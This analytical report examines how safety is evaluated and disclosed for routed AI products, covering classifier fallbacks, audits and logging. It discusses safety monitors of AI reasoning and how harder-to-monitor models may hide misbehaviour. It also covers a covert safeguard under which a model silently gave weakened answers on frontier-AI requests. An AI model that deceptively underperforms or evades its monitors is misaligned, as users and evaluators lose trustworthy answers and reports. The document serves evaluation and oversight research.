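The rule's main weakness appears in the tests of malicious use of agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer). Anthropic left Fable 5 out of these tests because including it would "conflate safeguards interventions with the model's own response". That is a good reason if the aim is to understand the model, but Fable 5's users get the model and its safeguards together.

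Anthropic argues that Fable 5 inherits the safety results for Mythos 5 and that its classifiers, which switch flagged requests to Opus 4.8, add further protection. This is probably true for malicious coding requests, since Mythos 5 refused 90% of them and Opus 4.8 refused 95%. For malicious computer use, such as collecting data on people without permission, Mythos 5 refused 86% and Opus 4.8 refused 82%. Switching those requests could make the product slightly less safe, although the difference is small and could be due to chance. The new classifiers would rarely flag such tasks anyway, because they are designed to detect cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and a few other topics. The Mythos 5 figure is therefore a decent estimate for Fable 5, but testing Fable 5 itself would have settled the question.

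### One model with two very different results

The mental health tests show how much the rest of a product can matter even without a router. Anthropic simulated long conversations about suicide and self-harm and counted how often the model responded appropriately throughout.

| Model | Through the API, with no system prompt | In the Claude app |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 58% | 96% |
| Opus 4.8 | 61% | 85% |

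The difference comes mainly from the system prompt, the instructions that the app adds to every conversation. Anthropic rewrote it before launch to address weaknesses it had found in the model, such as suggesting substitutes for self-harm that clinicians dispute. The tests were small, with margins of error up to 14 percentage points, but Fable 5's improvement is far too large to be noise.

Anthropic published results for both the API and the Claude app. The API result alone would make the app look dangerous, while a business building a counselling service on the API would get a badly misleading picture from the app result alone. Anthropic also encourages developers to add safeguards like the app's.

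For general capability, Anthropic's summary table gives scores for both configurations on only four benchmarks. On three of them, Fable 5 scored within half a point of Mythos 5. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work in a computer's command line, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%, with 20.9% of Fable 5's runs switching to Opus 4.8. If Fable 5 did as well as Mythos 5 on the runs it finished alone, the success rate on the switched runs was

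(84.3 − 0.791 × 88.0) / 0.209 ≈ 70%.

Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% on the whole test by itself. Either the classifiers fired on harder tasks, or Opus did worse because it took over partway through. Anthropic could find out which by comparing Opus's results on the tasks it took over with its results on the same tasks when it started from the beginning. Readers can see the discrepancy only because Anthropic published both scores and the switching rate.

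For biology, the summary has scores only for Mythos 5. Mythos 5 scored 46.1% on the hard part of BioMysteryBench, compared with 40% for Opus 4.8. Most Fable 5 users would probably have got something closer to the lower score at launch because, as Mowshowitz noted, a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biology questions went to Opus 4.8.

### The audit with safeguards on

Anthropic ran its main behaviour audit on the bare Mythos 5. AI investigators tried to draw out bad behaviour in about 2,900 sessions, some of them on real but isolated computer systems. Anthropic then ran what it calls a lightweight version on the public product, testing Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 in about 440 sessions each, with their classifiers on and Fable 5's fallback working.

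The investigator was a version of Opus 4.8 that rarely refuses. It tried only misuse scenarios and could take at most 50 actions in a session. Fable 5 was less susceptible to misuse overall than the other two, and more than half of its conversations involved a switch to Opus 4.8.

This is the best evidence in either card about a routed system as a whole. In the main audit, the model without safeguards was about as easy to misuse as Opus 4.8, so the improvement probably came from the safeguards.

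The audit leaves several questions unanswered. Anthropic scored each session as a whole, so the scores don't show whether Fable 5 or Opus 4.8 gave the harmful answers that got through. The test was run with fallback on, but API customers have it off by default. The limit of 50 actions represents a casual attacker better than a persistent one. All the scenarios involved misuse, so the audit didn't test for behaviour such as deceiving the user or acting recklessly, which switching models mid-task might affect.

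In its launch announcement, Anthropic reasoned that Fable 5's alignment would be similar to that of Mythos 5 because they are the same underlying model. This reasoning is sound for the answers Fable 5 writes, but for those written by the fallback model, Opus 4.8, the conclusion holds only because Opus 4.8 got similar scores in the audit. If the fallback had been an older model with worse scores, the same reasoning would have led to the wrong conclusion.

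### The case for reporting on each model

Results for each model stay valid longer than results for a product, because the product can change whenever the developer retrains the router. A score for gpt-5-thinking stays valid as long as OpenAI doesn't change that model or its settings. Anthropic similarly describes its own product results as a snapshot from early June, because it updates system prompts and classifiers on a different schedule from models.

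Failure rates for individual models are also more useful to the many businesses that call a model directly, add their own instructions and perhaps build their own router. A failure rate for ChatGPT as a whole wouldn't help these businesses much.

Separate results for each model make problems easier to find. OpenAI's card reports that gpt-5-main was significantly worse than GPT-4o at refusing requests for threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content, though OpenAI's reviewers thought the failures involving sexually exploitative content were of low severity. In an average over the whole product, the better results of gpt-5-thinking might have masked this. Even if the average had shown a decline, nobody could have told whether a model or the router was the cause.

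The best argument for publishing test results for the strongest model without its safeguards is that outsiders can buy a subscription and test the product, but they usually can't test the model that way. Mythos 5 had no independent evaluations at launch, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. If Anthropic hadn't published results for the model without safeguards, the public would have had almost no evidence about what an attacker could gain by defeating the classifiers.

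### The case for reporting on the product

Developers make promises about the products people use. When Anthropic tells the public that Fable 5 is safe for general use, it means the model together with its classifiers, fallback and instructions. The self-harm results show that the score for the model alone can differ by almost 40 points from the score for the app.

Some failures occur only when models are combined, so testing each model separately can't detect them. For example, a router can send each model the requests it handles worst, or pass a half-finished task to a model that would have refused to start it.

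Outsiders can send requests to ChatGPT, but they don't have a representative sample of what people ask it. An average over ChatGPT's actual traffic therefore has to come from OpenAI or from someone OpenAI has given access to the data.

Product results go out of date, which is the usual objection to them, but an old result with a date on it is still more informative than none, and the developer can repeat the measurement. If a developer worries that revealing how its router behaves would help attackers or competitors, it could avoid most of that risk by publishing one failure rate for each test, without the share of requests that each model received.

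Safety results for each model can't replace results for the product, or vice versa, but product results are easier to add. A developer that has tested every model already has the requests and graders, so it can send the same requests through the product with little extra work, whereas one that has tested only the product would have to start again for each model. The right standard is therefore full results for each model plus at least one set of results for the product, with a log of which model answered. OpenAI met the standard for individual models unevenly and published no results for the product. Anthropic did better on product results, although its product audit was small.

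A developer that will publish only one kind of result should choose it based on the harm being assessed. It should publish the strongest model's results on help with a biological weapon, and the product's average result on bad medical advice.

Outside evaluators can help by accurately labeling what they tested. DeepLearning.AI's article describes the system Artificial Analysis tested as Fable 5 at maximum effort "with fallback to Claude Opus 4.8", so readers know that the score is for the two models together.

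### Later reports from OpenAI

OpenAI still names its cards after single models, such as GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-6 Astra. In April 2026, it added tests to the GPT-5 card that measure whether a monitor can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning. These tests covered gpt-5-thinking. The fast model writes no such reasoning, so this kind of monitor has less to read when the router picks that model.

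OpenAI defined one of Astra's main safeguards by activity as well as by model. In its safety overview, OpenAI reports that it monitors all tool-using work in Astra's public deployment for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that go against what the user or developer intended. This monitoring covers more than the biology monitor for GPT-5, which looked for one kind of content. It leaves out conversations in which Astra uses no tools, and it's unclear whether "deployment of Astra" includes smaller models that might take over from it.

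OpenAI also replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in a simulation. A monitor raised about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour with Astra as with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Real tasks are better evidence about everyday use than invented scenarios, although OpenAI's staff may not use the model as customers do. The result also depends on the monitor's accuracy, and OpenAI discloses in the Astra card that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. If the monitor misses more of Astra's misbehaviour, flags could have fallen by more than misbehaviour did.

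### Fable 5.1

Anthropic kept its rule of choosing a configuration for each test when it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review posted on the forum LessWrong, treats the two as the same model with classifiers added to one. This describes the weights well, but it can mislead people about any topic that triggers the classifiers.

The main advance is that Anthropic measured the classifiers more directly. It collected examples of cyber work, partly by sampling real traffic, and counted how many the classifiers blocked. They caught essentially all the examples in the harmful categories. They also blocked far fewer defensive coding tasks than Fable 5's classifiers did, though more than Claude Opus 5's. Readers most need these two measurements when a router is used as a safeguard, because they show how much harmful work it catches and how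 often it stops harmless work. Since the classifiers passed the test almost perfectly, it can't show how close they are to failing, and the next version will need harder examples.

Anthropic also repeated its comparison with safeguards turned on, using about 720 scenarios, roughly a third as many as in the main audit. All were conversations in which the investigator made up any tool results, so the comparison didn't cover work on real computer systems, where a switch partway through a task could do the most damage.

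Anthropic again concludes in the card that the public version gives no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does, and again publishes no cyber capability scores for that version. The conclusion seems too broad, because Anthropic also changed the classifiers to let Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code, and users get the stronger model on those requests. In a related test that asks a model to find flaws in open-source software and begin exploiting them, Mythos 5.1 found at least a crash in 78.7% of cases, compared with 61.5% for Opus 4.8 in the June version. Anthropic reasonably argues that access to source code helps defenders more than attackers. That is a reason to allow the extra help, but Anthropic should still have measured how much there is.

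The card also mentions that the stronger model, Mythos 5.1, powers Claude Security, which scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests fixes. Anthropic offers this product to all its Enterprise customers, so a complete account of who can reach Mythos 5.1 would have to include Claude Security and its restrictions.

### Routers for other companies' models

A company that routes requests among other developers' models can't answer these questions with a single system card. Someone assessing Cloudflare's router, for example, would need a card for every model in the pool. The cards would probably report results from different tests, so the assessor couldn't rank the models by safety or average their failure rates. One developer might also have tested its model with a monitor on, and that monitor might not run when a customer reaches the model through a gateway.

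The company that runs the router can best fill these gaps. It can run the same harmful requests on every model in the pool and log which model the router picks for each one. A customer with a fixed pool could do the same for its own product in a few days. Without such a test, good system cards are evidence only about the individual models, under the conditions each developer chose.

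## Keeping the claim valid after release

A routed system can become more or less safe without anyone changing a model. The developer might retrain the router, change a threshold, or choose a different model to take over flagged requests. Users might also start asking for different things. Each change makes some test results out of date but leaves others valid, so the developer doesn't have to repeat every test each time.

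### Four changes and the tests to repeat

Suppose the developer has kept its original results in a grid, with a row for each harmful request and a column for each reachable model. The router's choices determine which cells count towards the product's failure rate.

| Change | Results it makes out of date | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The developer retrains the router | The traffic average and the success rates for steering | Send every request through the router again and repeat the steering attacks |
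| The developer moves a threshold | The same two, plus a safety classifier's catch rate and false alarm rate | Recalculate from stored scores, then repeat the attacks, since requests near the threshold are the easiest to push across |
| The developer replaces a fallback model | The worst-model rate and all results for switched requests | Run every request on the new model, and test it in combination with the others |
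| Users change what they ask or how much | The traffic average | Take a new sample of traffic and reweight the rows |

Most retests take little new work because the developer can reuse the grid. In the earlier example, with 1,000 requests, six models and five repeats, filling the grid took 30,000 graded answers. Those answers all stay valid when the router is retrained, and the developer needs only 1,000 new routing decisions. These would also help reveal whether dishonest ratings had corrupted the router's training. If the developer stored the router's score for each request, it can calculate the effect of a new threshold before adopting it. Replacing one model means refilling one column, which takes 5,000 graded answers.

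This shortcut doesn't work for cascades or for products that can switch models partway through an answer, so the developer has to test the whole product again.

Shifts in usage are the easiest to miss because they can happen without anyone at the company changing the product. In a hypothetical product, the main model fails on 1% of harmful requests and the mini model on 5%. If more people reach their usage limits and the mini model's share of these requests rises from 2% to 20%, the average failure rate rises from 1.08% to 1.8%.

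A developer can also change a product by accident. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking on two settings because users preferred faster replies. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company unintentionally shortened the "Extended" setting too, and restored it on 4 February. There is no sign that this made the model less safe, but for more than three weeks any test of "Extended" ran on a different configuration under the same name.

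Customers can also change the routing. In mid-2026, according to OpenAI's guide for ChatGPT Enterprise customers, a workspace administrator could make the router send hard questions to a mini reasoning model instead of the full one. OpenAI's average for all of ChatGPT would not have applied to a company that did this.

### Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked and later made two of these changes. It moved the boundary of the biology classifier and replaced Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 as the model that answers flagged biology requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August, reports that the new classifier cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Fable 5 could now answer most questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork. Requests about virology,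 toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5.

The classifier learns from a "constitution", a set of rules that separates blocked content from allowed content. Anthropic rewrote the rules to specify in detail which harmless uses are allowed, asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. It then confirmed that the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful content and on biology research that could be used for good or harm.

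Anthropic published no other details of the check, such as the number of harmful requests it used, the share the classifier caught, or the results of any jailbreak attempts. "Generally" could mean 99% or 90%, and that difference matters a great deal for biological weapons.

The 85% reduction in fallbacks doesn't show whether the new classifier still catches dangerous requests. Suppose 10,000 biology requests a day triggered a fallback before the update, ten of them from people planning harm, and about 1,500 trigger one afterwards. If the new classifier missed five of the ten dangerous requests, the total would change by five, and the reduction would still be about 85%.

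A more informative check would run the same harmful requests through the old and new classifiers and count those that only the old one caught. If none of 1,000 requests were caught only by the old one, the true share would probably be below 0.3%. Anthropic may well have done something like this. The following month it published block rates for Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers, so it could presumably publish them for biology too.

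The update also reduced the safety margin Anthropic had used to justify its broad classifiers, so a small jailbreak might now give an attacker something useful. Jailbreak tests on the old biology classifier are therefore out of date.

The new fallback model needs its own tests. Flagged requests went to Opus 4.8 before Opus 5 replaced it, so testing whether the change added risk requires comparing those two models. Anthropic's announcement doesn't include that comparison. Anthropic instead argues that Opus 5 is less capable in biology than Fable 5 and can't give a malicious user as much help.

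### What an outsider could confirm

Outsiders can check the drop in false alarms fairly easily because someone measured them before the update. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, from June 2026, gave 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic test to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Opus answered all of them, while Fable 5's classifiers blocked 43.

| Subject | Blocked, out of 15 |
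|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 in each |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI got refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions, so the zero for computer security doesn't mean that the cyber classifiers were lenient. They probably react more to practical tasks than to textbook knowledge.

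The questions and the code are reusable, so anyone with access to Fable 5 could repeat the measurement. An 85% cut would leave about six blocks. Even with that result, the true reduction could be anywhere from roughly 70% to 95% because there are so few questions. The mix of questions also differs from Anthropic's, and Anthropic specifically set out to unblock school biology, so blocks might fall by more than 85%.

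The tester should record which platform they used. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* gives 6 August as the new classifier's release date in Anthropic's own apps and API, with Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry "to follow". Until those platforms have it, two customers could use the same model with different classifiers.

Missed harmful requests are much harder for an outsider to measure. A virologist could send ordinary professional questions and check whether the answers are labeled Opus 5, as Anthropic's description implies they should be. If many answers came from Fable 5, the classifier would be letting through work that Anthropic means to block. If they all came from Opus, that wouldn't show what happens when someone disguises a request. Testing that properly means sending realistic requests for help with a weapon, which could get an ordinary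 account banned, so Anthropic or a body it works with, such as the UK AI Security Institute, would have to do it.

### The safeguard users couldn't see

A log of which model answered won't show every change to a product. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately made the model's answers to some requests about frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, less effective without telling the user. Fable 5 still answered these requests itself, without the visible switch to Opus 4.8. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

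AI researchers found the paragraph within hours. The next day, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and the API would return a reason for each refusal.

Anthropic explained why it had originally hidden the safeguard in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Attackers can use the notices from a visible safeguard to probe it, so it has to be robust before launch. Making it robust takes time, and a classifier that covers all the likely rewordings will also catch more innocent requests. A hidden safeguard gives attackers no such feedback, so Anthropic could target it narrowly and release the model sooner. Anthropic also warned that users might see more false positives once the safeguard was visible.

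Secrecy does make a safeguard harder to probe, but it gave less protection here than it might seem. Anthropic had announced the safeguard, so a rival laboratory could have run the same tasks on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 and looked for suspiciously weak answers. Secrecy also made it hard to check Anthropic's claim that the hidden version had very few false positives, because users can't report a weakened answer if they don't know it was weakened.

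Critics mainly complained that a tool should either do what the user asks or tell the user that it won't. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, was appalled at losing access to a leading model "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the "secret sabotage" would strengthen the suspicion that laboratories use safety to justify monopoly. Making the switch visible largely answers the complaint about secrecy, but it doesn't address the objection from Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI that Anthropic would go on using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether.

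The critics' argument is stronger for safety testing. An evaluator who measured Fable 5's skill at AI research in the first days after release could have received deliberately weakened answers under the correct model name, and concluded that the model was less capable than it was. The 0.03% average does not rule this out, because most of that evaluator's requests might fall into the affected category. Evaluations of AI development skill from before the change need to be repeated. When the switch is visible, the evaluator can at least count the affected answers.

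Anthropic now applies the safeguard to a narrow set of tasks, including infrastructure for training across many machines and the design of AI chips. By September, it listed frontier AI development among the categories with its lowest false positive rates. If that is accurate, visible safeguards don't have to stay broad. The extra false positives resulted from launching before the classifier was ready.

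### ChatGPT's routing after GPT-5

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, the product chose a model for its users. The company has since let users make most of that choice themselves. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* give the dates.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 12 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 replaces GPT-5, with an Auto setting that still routes each request |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI removes automatic switching to the reasoning model for Free and Go, its two cheapest plans |
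| 17 March 2026 | For paying users, automatic switching becomes an option in the model menu's settings |
| 14 September 2026 | OpenAI retires it for the Plus and Pro plans |

The reported withdrawal in December 2025 did happen, but only for Free and Go users. They got the fast model by default and could still pick the reasoning model from a menu. OpenAI said it wanted to "maximize choice".

A traffic average from before that date would have been useless for those users. In the earlier GPT-5 example, sending all jailbreak prompts to the fast model instead of splitting them evenly would raise the average failure rate from about 3.6% to 6.6%. Outsiders cannot work out the real effect because OpenAI introduced GPT-5.2 on the same day, so comparing ChatGPT before and after would have measured the new models and the new routing together.

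The models that ChatGPT switches to when a user reaches a usage limit also kept changing. GPT-5.3 Instant Mini became the fallback for the fast model in April 2026, and GPT-5.5 Instant Mini replaced it in July. OpenAI's notices of these changes described improvements in tone, writing and accuracy but gave no safety results. Neither model appeared in the model menu, so an outsider could test one in ChatGPT only after using up a limit. For GPT-5.5 on the Plus plan, that meant sending up to 160 messages within three hours, according to OpenAI's guide to that model.

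As of early December 2026, Plus and Pro users can choose how long ChatGPT thinks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* explains that when a user selects GPT-6, one model, GPT-6 Sol, powers every level from Instant to Extra High. This is close to the single model OpenAI promised in August 2025. A safety result for Instant may still not hold for Extra High, but users know which level they chose.

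Automatic switching survives in several parts of the product:

- **Safety.** When OpenAI retired automatic switching for Plus and Pro, it added that ChatGPT could still switch "for safety purposes". The notice doesn't list what triggers a switch or which model takes over.
- **Usage limits.** On the $200 Pro plan, someone who reaches the weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro gets GPT-5.6 Thinking. That will have to change, because OpenAI has set a retirement date for GPT-5.6, as Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, reported.
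- **Business accounts.** ChatGPT can add reasoning by itself while the user has Instant selected. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* describes a "Higher intelligence" setting that controls this.
- **Voice.** ChatGPT's voice mode can call on GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra for harder questions.
- **Dots.** These are agents that keep working between conversations, and OpenAI is giving them a choice of models.

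OpenAI's dots deserve the most attention because a bad routing decision can lead to a harmful action as well as a bad answer. Each dot has its own cloud computer and access to the user's connected apps. OpenAI launched dots in September 2026 on GPT-6 Astra alone. In November, *ChatGPT Dots are getting smarter* (Sood, 2026) reported that dots would pick the best model for each task from a list including Astra and the faster GPT-6.1 Terra, and could use several on one job. Safety results for Astra therefore no longer cover the whole product, and OpenAI would need to test Terra in the same role and the two models working together.

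Which model free users get is less clear. In October, OpenAI announced that Free and Go would use GPT-6 Luna, but its December guide lists GPT-5.6 Luna for the same plans. One of the two may be out of date, or the rollout may be incomplete, so a reader can't tell from OpenAI's documents which model's safety results apply.

### What to log and disclose

For every turn, the developer should log the versions of the router and any safety classifier, the threshold, the exact model, its thinking level, the platform, and the reason for any switch. These records let the developer work out which results applied on a given day.

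Outsiders need less detail. A developer should publish:

- the current router and classifier versions, with the date of each change;
- each model's share of ordinary traffic and of a fixed set of harmful requests, since a model can answer few requests overall but most of the dangerous ones;
- the fallback rate for each topic and platform;
- the changes that trigger a retest, and the results of the latest one.

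If exact traffic shares are commercially sensitive, rounded ones would be enough for most purposes. The fallback rate needs to be reported with the classifier's catch rate and false alarm rate, because a drop in the fallback rate alone could mean fewer false alarms, more missed attacks, or fewer biologists using the product.

Some retest triggers are simple. A new model in the pool, a new router or classifier, or a changed threshold should each trigger the tests in the first table before the change reaches users. A gradual shift in traffic needs a numerical limit, which for two models is roughly:

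change in share that triggers a retest = largest acceptable rise in the failure rate / gap between the models' failure rates

Suppose a developer will accept a rise of half a percentage point. GPT-5's two main models were 6.1 points apart on jailbreak prompts about non-violent crime, so the developer should retest once the fast model's share of such prompts has risen by about eight points. For GPT-4o and Mixtral, which were 65.6 points apart in the steering experiments, the limit would be less than one point. The formula assumes that requests that switch models are typical, so a cautious developer would set the limit lower.

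No list of triggers will cover everything, so the developer also needs to monitor the live product. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. OpenAI had intended the update to improve the length of the model's replies.
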